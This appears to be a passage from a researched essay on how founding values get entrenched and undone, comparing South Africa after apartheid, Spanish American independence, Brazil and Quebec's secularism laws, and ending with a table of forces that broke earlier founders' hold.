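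Soldiers were best placed to reverse the outcome. Constand Viljoen, a former head of the Defence Force, planned to disrupt the 1994 election and have de Klerk removed. He told George Meiring, the serving chief, that the two of them and their men could take the country in an afternoon. Meiring agreed, but asked what they would do the morning after. Whites would still be outnumbered, and the foreign pressure and every other problem that had led the government to negotiate would remain.

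### Those who left

A few months before de Klerk legalised the ANC, researchers asked Afrikaner students how they would respond to an ANC government. Forty-four per cent said they would resist physically and another 32 per cent said they would emigrate. If the students had meant what they said, three-quarters of them would have fought or left.

Election day was peaceful. Viljoen gave up his plans in return for a promise that the new government would consider a *volkstaat*, an Afrikaner state carved out of South Africa. His party won close to half a million votes, but the *volkstaat* never came into being. Many whites have emigrated since 1994, but most stayed.

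A small group of Afrikaners tried to separate from the rest of South Africa without emigrating. In 1991 they settled Orania, a former construction workers' town on the Orange River that they had bought from the government. Only Afrikaners whom the community approves may live there, and residents do their own manual work as a matter of principle. The founders had concluded that apartheid failed because whites lived off the labour of people they refused to accept as fellow citizens. By doing without that labour, they avoided creating an excluded majority. The town also stayed very small, with about 3,000 people by the mid-2020s, or roughly one in a thousand Afrikaners.

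In February 2025 US President Donald Trump ordered his government to resettle Afrikaners as refugees, saying South Africa was discriminating against them, which the South African government denied. A first group of about 60 flew to the United States that May. In October the administration cut its limit on refugees from all countries to 7,500 for the coming year, with most of the places meant for Afrikaners. Even if Afrikaners had taken every place, fewer than one in 300 of them would have left South Africa.

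## What Latin American independence changed and what it left

Unlike South Africa's settlers, who lost power to the people they had excluded, Spanish America's settlers gained power. Between 1810 and 1826 the creoles, who already owned most of the mines and estates, drove out the king's officials and governed in their place. This changed who ruled, but it was a break only if the creoles also gave up their ancestors' values, which were roughly a Catholic king above everyone, a single church and a ranking of people by descent.

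### A headless kingdom

Most creole leaders did not want independence in 1808. In March of that year, supporters of the Spanish crown prince, Fernando, forced his father, Carlos IV, to abdicate. Napoleon exploited the quarrel by getting both men to France, taking over their rights to the throne and making his brother Joseph king. A text from the time, quoted in Mäder (2008), described the kingdom as headless.

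Since the sixteenth century, Spanish jurists had treated organised local communities, the *pueblos*, as the only essential part of the monarchy besides the king. If there was no lawful king, sovereignty returned to them. Towns in Spain and later in America therefore set up governing committees called juntas. Portillo (2024), in *The Coming of States?*, stresses that the juntas meant to look after the king's sovereignty until he came back, not to take it from him. So independence began partly as an attempt to preserve an old understanding with the crown, and the creoles had inherited the doctrine that eventually ended the king's rule in America.

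In January 1809, a central junta in Spain declared that the American lands were not colonies but an essential part of the monarchy, and invited them to send deputies. The historian Jaime Rodríguez O. calls this profoundly revolutionary in *Spain and America*, which Saylor Academy reprints. The voting was traditional. In Guadalajara, the city councillors chose three finalists, put their names in a bowl and had a child draw the winner, who was the bishop. Creoles noticed that each viceroyalty got one deputy, while each provincial junta in Spain had two.

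By 1810 French armies controlled most of Spain, and many Spanish Americans feared that Spain's authorities would hand them over to Napoleon. Juntas took power in Caracas, Buenos Aires, Bogotá and Santiago between April and September, all in Fernando's name. Civil wars soon followed, as regions and groups with their own grievances joined in. Caracas declared Venezuela independent in July 1811.

### The Cádiz constitution and the wars

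A parliament for the whole empire, the Cortes, opened in Cádiz in September 1810. About 220 deputies eventually sat in it, 67 of them from overseas. Its first act was to assume sovereignty on behalf of the nation. Portillo explains that "nation" had previously described a community, such as the Spanish or the Indians, without giving it any political rights. The argument for giving it rights came from family law, in which a father "emancipated" his children by releasing them from his control. The Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel had applied the term to nations. Spanish writers had long called the king the father of his peoples, so by the same reasoning his peoples could be released from his control.

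The constitution of 1812 made the king subordinate to the Cortes, which also abolished the Inquisition, forced labour and the tribute levied on Indians. Men could vote even if they owned no property or could not read, but those with African ancestry were excluded. Rodríguez says this gave political rights to a larger share of men than Britain, the United States or France did. He cites the historian François-Xavier Guerra's finding, from an 1813 election census, that 93 per cent of adult men in Mexico City had the right to vote. Hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps more than a million, took part in elections or local government across Spanish America between 1812 and 1814.

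These figures cover people who had the right to vote, not all of whom voted. Portillo points out that early constitutions denied citizenship to women and domestic servants because the law treated them as dependent on a head of household. Voting was also widest on the royalist side. Only a few thousand people voted when the Mexican insurgents elected their own congress.

Fernando returned in 1814 and abolished the constitution. Royal forces then crushed most of the insurgent movements, and only the Río de la Plata, roughly today's Argentina, remained beyond their control. For a few years, the king's return nearly solved the problem his absence had helped create. But he ruled more autocratically than his predecessors had, and in 1820 Spanish liberals forced him to restore the constitution.

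Mexico's leaders then asked for a self-governing kingdom under a Spanish prince. The Cortes refused, royalist officers changed sides, and Mexico became independent in 1821 under a plan that still offered the throne to Fernando or one of his relatives. In northern South America and Peru, republicans led by Simón Bolívar and others won by force. They won the decisive battle at Ayacucho in Peru in December 1824, and the last royalist troops surrendered in 1826. Rodríguez thinks Bolívar was more a conqueror of five countries than their liberator, since most people there preferred the Cádiz system to his republics.

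### A new source of authority

Guerra did more than anyone to establish the view that these years were a real break. His 1992 book, translated into English as *Modernity and Independence* (2026), argues that the crisis of 1808 transformed how people in Spain and America imagined society and politics. In *De la política antigua a la política moderna* (2003), he described the change as the victory of a new kind of legitimacy, with a new political language and new values. He saw institutional, social and economic changes as only part of the revolution.

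Rodríguez also sees a great political revolution, but Age of Revolutions' *Revoluciones hispánicas and Atlantic History* (2021) notes that he and Guerra start from very different perspectives. Guerra emphasises the tension between tradition and modernity, while Rodríguez argues that Spanish Americans built representative government out of their own traditions. This continuity makes his case for a break slightly awkward, but old traditions can still produce something new. No sixteenth-century jurist who wrote about the rights of towns had proposed that an elected parliament should permanently outrank the king.

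The republics also lasted, at a time when kings or emperors ruled nearly all of Europe. Mexico had two short-lived empires, and the Dominican Republic returned to Spanish rule from 1861 to 1865, but no Spanish American country went back to monarchy for good. Hilda Sabato's *Republics of the New World* (2018) draws together research on how republican politics worked in practice, through elections, citizen militias and the press. In a review, Pinto Vallejos welcomes her picture of a "republican experiment" in place of the usual one of anarchy and lawless strongmen.

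Rodríguez adds that even dictators had to acknowledge constitutional government in principle. Rulers had once governed by inheritance and the grace of God, but now they had to claim that the nation had chosen them. Even if this change was only in name, it mattered because their opponents could use the same claim against them.

### Morse and the missing keystone

Richard Morse's chapter in Hartz's book traced Spanish America's institutions to the sixteenth century, an account that closely fits the idea of a feudal fragment. According to Charles Hale's *The Reconstruction of Nineteenth-Century Politics in Spanish America*, Morse thought this origin had left the region with a lasting "cultural and institutional fix". Morse called the whole period from 1760 to 1920 "colonial" because the region was then open to foreign liberal ideas that never took root.

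Morse (1978), in *The Political Foundations of Latin America*, called the old order Thomist, after the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Society was a hierarchy of groups, each with its own duties and often its own courts, and the king kept them in order. He answered to God and his conscience, not to an assembly. Officials and courts constantly quarrelled over their powers, which strengthened the king because only he could settle the quarrels. Even a single Indian could appeal to him or his viceroy.

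After Napoleon removed the Spanish king, no creole general or imported prince could command the same obedience. Armed leaders, the caudillos, competed for national treasuries and church property much as the conquistadors had competed for land. Morse argued that countries became stable again only when they rebuilt an office that stood above the factions. Chile did so with its constitution of 1833. The first presidents under it each served two five-year terms, and the official candidate, usually picked by his predecessor, generally won. Mexico did so after the revolution of 1910. The state claimed the subsoil, as the crown had, and workers and employers each dealt mainly with the government instead of with one another. Many clauses of the 1917 constitution went unenforced for years without much complaint, much as the colonists used to acknowledge royal edicts without carrying them out.

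But almost any government could fit this description. Mexico's revolution was fiercely hostile to the church, yet Morse counted it as deeply Hispanic, because living traditions "accommodate to many guises and purposes". Hale also discusses Claudio Véliz, who agreed that modern Latin America was returning to its own tradition but placed that tradition in the eighteenth century instead of the sixteenth. The resemblance is fairly loose if two scholars can match the same modern states to Spain in different centuries. Morse also did not identify who taught the old idea of authority to Mexicans born generations after the last viceroy. Mexico built one of the region's strongest presidencies after doing more than most of its neighbours to weaken the church, the most obvious teacher.

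Some of the best evidence for Morse comes from Rodríguez, who says that most Spanish Americans, including the large indigenous peasantry, favoured a constitutional monarchy after independence. So support for monarchy continued after the king's rule ended. But a constitutional monarch answers to a legislature, unlike the ruler Morse describes.

### Estates, priests and strongmen

It is easier to show that the social hierarchy survived independence than that an idea did. Stanley and Barbara Stein, whose 1970 book Hale discusses, argued that creole landowners restored the hierarchy after the popular uprisings of the independence years. On their account, nobody seriously challenged the exploitation of the poor until 1910 in Mexico and perhaps 1930 elsewhere. Wolf and Hansen (1967), in *Caudillo Politics*, point out that the Spanish crown had worked hard to limit how much land and status the colonial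 gentry could get. Independence removed those limits, so it may even have strengthened the landowners.

The new states abolished titles of nobility but, according to Portillo, kept clear ethnic divisions and special privileges for the clergy, the army and merchants. In 1821 the Argentine province of Córdoba promised everyone the same form of trial, then let priests and soldiers keep their own courts. Peru brought back Indian tribute in 1826 under a new name and collected it until 1854. Mexico's constitution of 1824 followed the Cádiz rules on voting, but most South American governments required voters to own property or be able to read.

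The founders' religion was even more secure. The Cádiz constitution declared Catholicism the nation's only true faith forever and banned the practice of any other, and many of the new republics copied it. The parish usually served as the electoral district, the parish register supplied the list of voters, and priests sat on the local electoral committees, so being a citizen depended on being a parishioner. The new political language that Guerra describes reached many voters through the Church, which had done the most to teach the old one.

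Rodríguez attributes military rule largely to the long wars in northern South America, and notes that civilians stayed in charge in Chile and the Río de la Plata. This explains Bolívar better than it explains Juan Manuel de Rosas, who dominated Buenos Aires for most of the period from 1829 to 1852, although the city had largely escaped those wars. Wolf and Hansen's account, which Morse adopted, puts more weight on landed families. These families expanded their estates by taking over more land and labourers, so they fought one another and resisted any strong central government. A caudillo held power by uniting enough of these families.

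### Mexico's reform laws

In the 1850s Mexican liberals attacked much of this inheritance. An 1855 law named after Benito Juárez, the justice minister, took civil cases away from church and military courts. The next year Miguel Lerdo de Tejada, the finance minister, required the church and other corporate bodies to sell most of their land and buildings. The constitution of 1857 incorporated both changes and, unlike earlier ones, did not make Catholicism the national religion. Conservatives rebelled, and during the civil war Juárez's government nationalised church property, separated church and state, introduced civil marriage and, in 1860, established freedom of worship. The conservatives then backed a French invasion that made an Austrian archduke, Maximilian, emperor of Mexico, but the liberals defeated and executed him in 1867.

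In about five years, the liberals removed most of the legal privileges the church had held for more than three centuries. This is hard to reconcile with Morse's view that liberal ideas never took hold in the region. Hale found that politicians kept fighting over the 1857 constitution even under the dictator Porfirio Díaz, though historians generally think it had become a dead letter by then. He thinks the wars fought in its name had given it an "aura of sanctity". The movement that brought down Díaz in 1911 drew on that constitutional tradition.

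Yet Hale says the reformers took much of their inspiration from Spain's Bourbon ministers and the Cádiz deputies, who had also wanted the state to control the church. He concedes that liberalism made little headway in Latin America as a value system, as opposed to a set of political and economic rules. The Lerdo law ended one inherited privilege but perversely helped the great estates grow. It applied to the common lands of Indian villages as well as to the church, and wealthy buyers could best afford the land that came on the market.

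### Brazil's royal independence

Brazil kept its royal house when it became independent. When Napoleon invaded Portugal in late 1807, the Portuguese court and government escaped to Rio de Janeiro. King João VI went home in 1821 and left his son Pedro in charge. Pedro declared independence in 1822, with little fighting compared with Spanish America. In 1823 he dissolved the assembly that was writing a constitution and had ten men he had chosen write one instead. Their constitution gave him a "moderating power" over the other branches of government. Brazil remained a single country and a monarchy until 1889, and it kept slavery until 1888.

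Spain and Portugal lost their mainland American colonies within a few years of each other, so the Spanish king's removal was not necessary for independence. It does much more to explain why Spanish America had long wars, split into many countries and became republican. It cannot explain why landowners stayed dominant, because they did so both with a king and without one.

Even the contrast in unity has other possible causes. Morse notes that Portugal had centralised its government before it colonised Brazil, and that gold strikes from the 1690s tied the colony's regions together. Property owners in the four most influential provinces, home to more than half the population, also put up with central rule because they feared a slave revolt. Those provinces had only two free people for every slave.

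Brazil had no active monarch from 1831, when Pedro abdicated and left a five-year-old heir, until 1840, when politicians declared the boy of age. Revolts broke out from north to south during those years. Having an active monarch again did not quickly end them, and they continued for about another decade.

Morse also says that Brazilians never regarded their monarch with the religious awe that supposedly held Spanish America together. If so, the Brazilian monarchy survived without the belief he thought so important. Spanish America's more important loss in 1808 may have been an accepted way of deciding who was in charge, rather than a sacred figure. João had brought Portugal's way of deciding this to Brazil, along with his ministers and clerks.

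Slavery lasted longer under Brazil's monarchy than in any of the republics. Cuba, which stayed under the Spanish crown, kept it until 1886. But Brazil and Cuba also had large plantation economies that depended on slavery, while Mexico had few slaves left to free when it abolished slavery in 1829, so monarchy may not be the reason slavery lasted longer in Brazil and Cuba.

### Form and substance in four countries

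The table applies the four tests to the period from independence to about 1890.

| Country | Law | Institutions | Practice and belief | Who rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Republic from 1824; church lost most legal privileges in 1855–60 | State took over church property and civil marriage after 1859 | Wide voting from 1812; still Catholic | Creoles at first; Juárez, a Zapotec Indian, from 1858 |
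| Peru | Republic from the 1820s; Indian tribute and slavery until 1854 | Church and city corporations carried over from the viceroyalty | Early elections; little sign of wider change | Creole and mestizo officers |
| Argentina | No lasting national constitution until 1853, when slavery also ended | Provinces largely governed themselves until the 1850s | Early elections; milder conflict over the church | Landowners and provincial strongmen |
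| Brazil | Monarchy until 1889; slavery until 1888 | Royal government moved from Lisbon and stayed | Slaveholding remained ordinary until late | Portuguese royal house until 1889 |

All three republics broke with hereditary monarchy. This was a change of substance because obedience to the king had itself been a founding value. Their other founding values mostly survived independence. In Peru, independence in 1821 came close to being a change of form only. General San Martín asked Lima's notables for a statement in favour of independence, and the city's corporations then attended the proclamation as they would have attended a viceroy's entrance. Portillo sees no social transformation in these events.

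Mexico comes closest to passing all the tests, but it needed two bursts of change a generation apart. The evidence is weakest on practice and belief, because nobody polled nineteenth-century Mexicans. Civil registers might help show whether the reform laws had reached daily life by 1880. The laws had done so if most couples in ordinary villages were marrying before a civil official, but if nearly all still went only to the priest, the break had stopped at the law and the institutions.

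Brazil shows how little a government's name can reveal about how it rules. When the army overthrew the emperor in 1889, the president of Venezuela remarked that the only republic in America had disappeared. He was praising the empire's constitutional habits, which were better than those of many republics, but slavery had been legal in Brazil until eighteen months before the coup.

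## How new values were entrenched after the break

People who end one order usually try to make the next one hard to remove, as Mexico's liberals did in 1857. If they succeed, the society is still locked in, but to different values. In Quebec, for example, politicians have spent almost twenty years trying to make state secularism permanent, and the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on their main secularism law on 27 November 2026.

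### How laïcité became law

Quebec's governments took over schools and hospitals in the 1960s without declaring the state secular. The campaign for a secular state came forty years later. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Secularism in Quebec* traces it to disputes in 2006 over exemptions for religious minorities, such as whether a young Sikh could carry a ceremonial dagger at school in Montreal. A public commission led by the scholars Gérard Bouchard and Charles Taylor then recommended that judges, prosecutors, police officers and prison guards wear no religious symbols. In 2013 a Parti Québécois government proposed a wider ban, which was dropped when the Liberals won the election of April 2014.

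The Coalition Avenir Québec (CAQ), a nationalist party, succeeded in June 2019 with the Act respecting the Laicity of the State, or Bill 21, the first law to declare Quebec "a lay State". It established laïcité, a strict form of state secularism, by barring police officers, judges, government lawyers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. The ban also covered public school teachers, whom the commission had left out. Taylor was among the law's critics. Existing employees kept the right to wear symbols in their jobs, so the ban affects more of the workforce as those employees retire. That year the legislature also voted to take down the crucifix that had hung above the speaker's chair since Duplessis's time.

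Bill 21 limits freedom of religion, which the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects. But section 33 of the Charter, the "notwithstanding" clause, lets a legislature declare that a law applies despite certain rights, including freedom of religion and equality. The declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it. The clause can't be used to override the right to vote, and legislatures must normally face an election at least every five years, so before a declaration comes up for renewal, voters can replace the legislators who made it. Quebec made its declaration for Bill 21 in 2019 and renewed it in 2024, so the next renewal is due in 2029. If the declaration lapsed, Bill 21 would still be law, but courts could strike it down.

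The act also overrides Quebec's own 1975 charter of rights. To protect one result of the break, the legislature had to set aside another.

### What the Supreme Court decided

Teachers, religious organisations, civil liberties groups and the English Montreal School Board challenged the law. Six of the seven judges who heard the case found that Quebec had used the override validly, according to *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), the Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language summary of its judgment, 2026 SCC 41. Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote that a legislature does not have to show that it has an important objective, or wait for a court to rule against the law, before using the override.

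All seven judges agreed on one exception, for elected members of the National Assembly, Quebec's legislature. Bill 21's requirement that people uncover their faces while carrying out public functions cannot apply to them because it infringes the democratic rights in section 3 of the Charter, which the override does not cover.

The closest vote on whether Bill 21 would survive concerned women's equality. Section 28 of the Charter guarantees its rights equally to men and women "notwithstanding anything in this Charter", and opponents of the law argued that the ban falls most heavily on Muslim women who wear headscarves. CBA National Magazine's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026) reports that the court rejected this challenge four to three. The majority treated section 28 as a guide to interpreting other rights, while the dissenters thought it conferred a right that no legislature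 can override.

In *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong* (2026), the political scientist Emmett Macfarlane agrees with the dissenters. He points out that an early draft of section 28 made an exception for the override clause, and that the drafters removed the exception after women's organisations objected. This is strong evidence that someone wanted sex equality to be beyond the override. Wagner found no sign in the same history that those organisations wanted discrimination by sex to rank above other kinds.

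Four of the seven judges also said that a court may declare that a law violates rights while the override keeps it in force, although the court issued no declaration on Bill 21. A declaration would have no legal effect, but Justice Andromache Karakatsanis wrote that it could "promote democratic accountability" by showing citizens how their representatives had overridden their rights (quoted in Mach, 2026, *SCC’s Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses*). Quebec's new premier, Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, welcomed the judgment but was uneasy about this part of it (Dougherty, 2026, *Plamondon happy Bill 21 upheld, but concerned by new Supreme Court powers*).

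Courts may still lose this power. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, doubts that the four judges created a binding rule, because three of them would have struck the law down anyway and so did not strictly need to decide the point. The court will consider the question again in March 2027, in a case about Saskatchewan's law on pupils' pronouns. Nine judges will hear the case, and three of them have not yet given a view on the question.

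### Completion or new orthodoxy

Supporters see laïcité as the end of a process that began in the 1960s. The Rassemblement pour la laïcité's *Jugement de la Cour suprême sur la Loi 21* (2026), a statement by a secularist campaign group, calls the law part of Quebec's legitimate and historic wish for a secular state. It argues that people who represent the state must be neutral in appearance as well as in fact, a standard it takes from an earlier Supreme Court judgment. It also mentions parents of many origins who told the courts that they valued secular schools. On this view, a teacher's headscarf raises the same problem as a nun's habit once did, because in both cases a representative of the state wears religious dress while teaching children who must attend school.

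History only partly supports the belief that Bill 21 completes the work of the 1960s reformers. They changed who ran the schools but still wanted the church involved in them, and rules about what lay teachers could wear came half a century later. People who hold this belief are partly crediting the reformers with a later generation's ideas. Afrikaners did the same, with much less basis, when they credited their ancestors with the idea of being a chosen people.

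Critics say the law is neutral only on paper. It bans crosses as well as turbans, kippahs and hijabs, but an observant Sikh may have to give up a career to obey it, while a lapsed Catholic gives up nothing. Karakatsanis and Justice Michelle O'Bonsawin wrote that the ban treats visible religious minorities as less worthy of taking a full part in Quebec society, according to the Rassemblement, which disagrees with them. Tom Mulcair, a former leader of Canada's New Democratic Party, warned in *The Quebec Supreme Court ruling was the tip of the intolerance iceberg* (2026) that premiers would now use the override against minorities elsewhere. The Catholic Church once relied on the state to protect its position but now depends on the same freedom of religion as everyone else, and its bishops have joined the critics, according to The Catholic Register's *Canadian bishops, rights groups voice concerns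 over Bill 21 ruling*.

The critics' case became stronger on 2 April 2026, when the National Assembly passed Bill 9 by 76 votes to 28. Bill 21 mostly regulates state employees, but Bill 9 also regulates the public. *Quebec’s Bill 9* (Introvigne, 2026), a hostile account, says that the law closes prayer rooms in universities, requires faith-based schools to make worship optional and hold it outside school hours, and bans collective prayer in streets and parks unless the municipality has authorised it. Fines can exceed $1,000. The minister responsible, Jean-François Roberge, said that "religious practice will end in our public institutions", which he said were not places of worship. The government defended the rule on outdoor prayer as a way to stop groups from taking over public space.

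The argument from neutrality works less well for Bill 9, because a student praying in a spare room does not represent the state as a police officer does. The Archbishop of Montreal warned that banning public prayer undermined basic democratic freedoms. Still, Quebec's secular order is much milder than "orthodoxy" suggests. Nobody has to profess unbelief, and opponents of these laws sit in the legislature, publish freely and take the government to court.

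### The constitution that failed

In October 2025 the CAQ government introduced a bill to give Quebec a written constitution. This might have entrenched the new values more firmly than a law that depends on a five-year override. Critics attacked the bill repeatedly over the following months, and Haroun Bouazzi, a member of the left-wing party Québec solidaire, called it "assimilationist", according to L'Écho de Laval's *Constitution* (2026).

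The Liberals and Québec solidaire held up the constitution bill in committee. On 11 June 2026, a day before the session ended, the justice minister, Simon Jolin-Barrette, abandoned it (*Jolin-Barrette fait une croix sur sa constitution*, L'Écho de Laval, 2026). The government could have cut off debate and forced a vote. Asked why it had not, Jolin-Barrette said the choice belonged to the government's house leader and to Christine Fréchette, who had become premier in April. A constitution that one party forced through would have been fairly weak protection, since a later majority could presumably have repealed it the same way.

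The CAQ then collapsed in the October election. A live count that night showed it leading in no district (CP24, *Quebec sovereigntist party will form minority government, CTV News projects*, 2026). The Parti Québécois won 59 seats, five short of a majority (Global News, *Quebec premier-designate Paul St-Pierre Plamondon to be sworn in and unveil cabinet*, 2026). But Bill 21 has probably become more than the CAQ's project, since it still has support from other parties. During the campaign, Plamondon promised to oppose any unfavourable ruling, without saying how (Bergeron, *Laïcité*, 2026), and the Conservative leader, Éric Duhaime, was among the first to welcome the judgment.

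### Why Quebecers support the ban

How long laïcité lasts depends partly on why people favour it. In a Synopsis poll of 2,000 Canadians in September 2020, 70 per cent of Quebecers wanted to ban police officers from wearing religious symbols, compared with 49 per cent of other Canadians. Researchers combined six questions into a scale of support for secularism from 0 to 1, on which Quebec averaged 0.71 and the rest of Canada 0.54.

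Less religious people were more secularist everywhere. Of the aspects of religiosity, hostility to the clergy's influence best predicted support for secularism. This hostility had a similar effect in Quebec and elsewhere but was more common in Quebec, which fits supporters' account that Quebecers remember when priests ran their society.

Critics can point to the finding that people with colder feelings towards Jews, Muslims, Hindus, Buddhists and Sikhs were also more secularist. Part of this link may arise because the secularism scale included a question about accommodating religious minorities. Quebecers were colder towards these groups than other Canadians were, scoring 0.46 against 0.36 on another scale from 0 to 1. Prejudice against ethnic minorities does not explain support for secularism, since Quebecers with colder feelings towards Black, Asian, Indigenous and Latino people were, if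 anything, slightly less secularist.

Neither low religiosity nor dislike of religious minorities seems to account for most of the gap in support for secularism between Quebec and the rest of Canada. Quebecers scored 0.08 lower on religiosity, and a full point on that scale went with a difference of about 0.3 to 0.37 in support for secularism. Religiosity would therefore account for about 0.03 of the 0.17 gap. The same rough calculation for feelings towards religious minorities also gives about 0.03.

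Language had a larger effect. After allowing for differences in religiosity and other attitudes, French speakers scored 0.23 higher than others in Quebec and 0.08 higher in the rest of Canada. Liberal views on issues such as abortion and same-sex marriage were also more closely associated with secularism in Quebec than elsewhere. So laïcité may have become part of what it means to be a French-speaking Quebecer, as Catholicism once was. In 1905 the politician Thomas Chapais called a French Canadian who had stopped being Catholic "a monstrosity". The survey provides no evidence that French speakers who oppose Bill 21 face similar pressure, but it would be worth asking them.

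The law's future depends partly on why people support it. If they support it because they remember clerical rule, support should weaken as the last people taught by nuns and brothers die, and polls should already show less support among the young. If support rests on national identity, schools and politicians can pass it on to people who never lived under clerical rule.

### Expiry, supermajority and "forever"

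South Africa protected its new values more strongly. Section 1 of its 1996 constitution lists them, including human dignity, equality, non-racialism, non-sexism and universal adult suffrage. Changing that section requires the support of at least 75 per cent of the National Assembly, or 300 of its 400 members, and six of the nine provinces in the second chamber. The same threshold applies to changing the amendment rule itself, so a smaller majority cannot weaken the rule first and then change the values.

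Most of the rest of the constitution, including the Bill of Rights, can be amended only with two-thirds of the Assembly. The ANC's best result, just under 70 per cent in 2004, gave it enough seats to meet that threshold but not the higher one. By 2021 it no longer had two-thirds. That year it tried to amend the property clause to let the state take land without compensation, and got 204 of the 267 votes it needed. In January 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa signed an ordinary law that allows this in some cases. A supermajority rule can therefore block an amendment without stopping a government from pursuing a similar aim under the existing text.

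The two systems also protect different people. Quebec's override shields the current majority's laws from claims that minorities bring to court. South Africa's rule restricts future majorities and protects the equality of all citizens, including whites. It falls short of the veto de Klerk wanted, because blocking a change to section 1 in the Assembly takes more than a quarter of the members, and his party won only about a fifth of the vote in 1994.

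Quebec and South Africa used different kinds of entrenchment. Quebec's kind expires unless it is renewed, so its supporters have to keep winning votes, while South Africa's stays in force until a supermajority removes it. On a probabilistic definition of lock-in, South Africa's kind is not necessarily more durable. Suppose a legislature has a 99 per cent chance of renewing an override every five years. The override's chance of lasting a century, or 20 renewals, is 0.99²⁰, about 82 per cent, which is the same as for a supermajority clause with a 1 per cent chance of repeal every five years. If the chance of renewal is 95 per cent, the override's chance of lasting a century falls to 36 per cent.

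Quebec has renewed its override only once, so nobody can yet say which figure is closer. The Rassemblement concedes that an override needing renewal every five years is no long-term solution. Laïcité is dominant in Quebec, but the law gives its opponents a regular chance to end its protection, which opponents of the clerical order never had. It is too early to call laïcité a new lock-in, though a third or fourth renewal with little debate would be a reason to reconsider.

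A third degree of entrenchment would be one that nobody can undo. Constitutions have often included clauses meant to be permanent. The Cádiz constitution's clause on Catholicism was supposed to hold "forever", but Fernando abolished the constitution after two years. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids any amendment that would affect the principle of human dignity, but its last article allows the German people to replace it with a new constitution. Such clauses have always depended on judges, officials and soldiers willing to enforce them, but clauses enforced by AI might not.

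## Which forces undid founder lock-in

Whether AI could permanently protect a founding clause depends on which forces it would have to stop. Six forces may have undone earlier founders' hold on their societies, and accounts of these cases often treat several as one. The definitions below are narrow enough that a case can fail to meet them.

- Renewed contact: a fragment's isolation ends. Contact has to have risen noticeably in the decades before the break.
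- Dependence on outsiders: the society needs money, trade or recognition that outsiders can refuse, or that they can use to pay for an alternative to the old order.
- Reform inside the carrier institution: people with authority in the body that passes on the founding values change what it teaches, or stop defending the old order. They may be responding to outside pressure, but they must belong to the institution.
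- Turnover of generations: people raised under the old order die, and people with different values take their place. Nobody has to change their mind.
- Pressure from an excluded majority: its members make the order more expensive to run, for example by striking or rebelling.
- Collapse of an outside authority: a king, empire or church beyond the society's borders, whose backing made the order legitimate, stops functioning. A change in that authority's policy is not enough.

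In the table, "present" means that a force was at work before or during the break and that historians broadly agree it contributed. "Disputed" means that historians disagree or that the evidence is mixed. The last column covers only the end of royal rule, because Spanish America's other founding values mostly survived independence.

| Force | Quebec, from 1960 | South Africa, to 1994 | Spanish America, 1808–26 |
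|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed contact | Disputed: contact had never stopped | Disputed: foreign trade and lending were under pressure | Disputed: liberal ideas arrived from about 1760, but Morse thought they never took root |
| Dependence on outsiders | Disputed: federal money helped pay for lay services | Disputed: banks stopped renewing loans in 1985, with uncertain effect | Absent at the start: foreign recognition came later |
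| Reform inside the carrier institution | Present: Catholic youth movements, then the Second Vatican Council | Present: Dutch Reformed Church and Broederbond, 1986 | Disputed: the Cortes put the nation above the king, but the church taught much the same as before |
| Turnover of generations | Present: the young hardly took up churchgoing | Disputed: Afrikaners' fears barely changed, but young black people had more schooling | Absent: royal rule ended within a generation |
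| Excluded majority | Absent: French-speaking Catholics could vote | Present: strikes, boycotts and revolt | Disputed: popular risings, but creoles took power |
| Collapse of an outside authority | Absent: Rome changed its teaching but did not collapse | Absent: the Soviet Union was an enemy, not a source of legitimacy | Present: Napoleon removed the king in 1808 |

### What the three cases share

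No force is clearly present in all three cases. Reform inside the carrier institution comes closest. It was present in Spanish America if the Cortes of Cádiz counts as part of the monarchy, which it probably should, since it governed in the absent king's name. But priests did more than the Cortes's deputies to teach ordinary people whom to obey, and the priests' message changed much less.

In each case, people trying to save all or part of the old order made some of the most important early changes, so rules aimed at its enemies would not have stopped them. Quebec's bishops set up the youth movements to keep the young Catholic. The Broederbond wanted Afrikaners to survive as a people, and Latin America's first juntas held power for a king they expected to return.

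The order in which these forces arrived varied by region. In Quebec, reform within the church began in 1931, about thirty years before the government took over the schools. In South Africa, the strikes of 1973 and the Soweto rising of 1976 came a decade before the church and the Broederbond changed their positions, so reform there was probably in part a response to pressure from below. In Spanish America, new ideas and the Bourbon reforms had caused friction for decades, but most creole leaders still supported monarchy when Napoleon deposed the Spanish king.

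The collapse of an outside authority was the least necessary of these forces. Quebec and South Africa broke from their founding values without such a collapse, and Brazil became independent with its royal house intact. Spanish America might have kept a monarchy for longer if Fernando had stayed on his throne, but it would probably not have remained under Spanish rule permanently.

Apartheid might also have ended without foreign pressure. *Sanctions on South Africa* concludes that the sanctions of the mid-1980s probably played a very small part in ending it, because they did limited economic damage and political change came only after a long delay. It suggests that their main effect was psychological. The banks did more harm, but they were reacting largely to the revolt in the townships. If the excluded majority had not revolted, South Africa's dependence on foreign loans would have been much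 less of a weakness.

Generational turnover explains how far Quebec changed better than it explains when the change began. If later generations had gone to Mass as often as Catholics born before 1946, attendance in 2005 would have been more than twice as high. But turnover cannot explain why many older Catholics stopped attending in the ten years after 1965.

### Hartz's candidate

Hartz expected renewed contact to end the fragments' immobility. Quebec fits this theory poorly because it had traded with the United States and received American newspapers, films and radio programmes long before 1960. Hundreds of thousands of French Canadians had also moved to New England to work, and many kept in touch with relatives at home. This contact might have weakened the old order gradually, but it doesn't explain why churchgoing collapsed in the 1960s rather than the 1920s.

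Television is a better candidate because it was new in the 1950s, but it also reached French speakers in other provinces, who left the church more slowly. The first signs of change may predate television. According to McRae, Bélanger saw the cracks of the 1930s as forerunners of an opening to liberalism in the 1950s, after two centuries of quiet.

South Africa's old order ended while sanctions and the banks' withdrawal were reducing some kinds of outside contact. Earlier contact had strengthened the old order, through Bourget's French missions in Quebec and Kuyper's Dutch theology in South Africa.

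Contact can dramatically change a society that has been truly isolated. Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, mention the village of Peri, on the island of Manus, and the Polynesian community of Tikopia, which both abandoned their traditional practices for European customs within one generation of contact. Neither was a settler fragment, but both were much closer to the isolation Hartz described than Quebec ever was.

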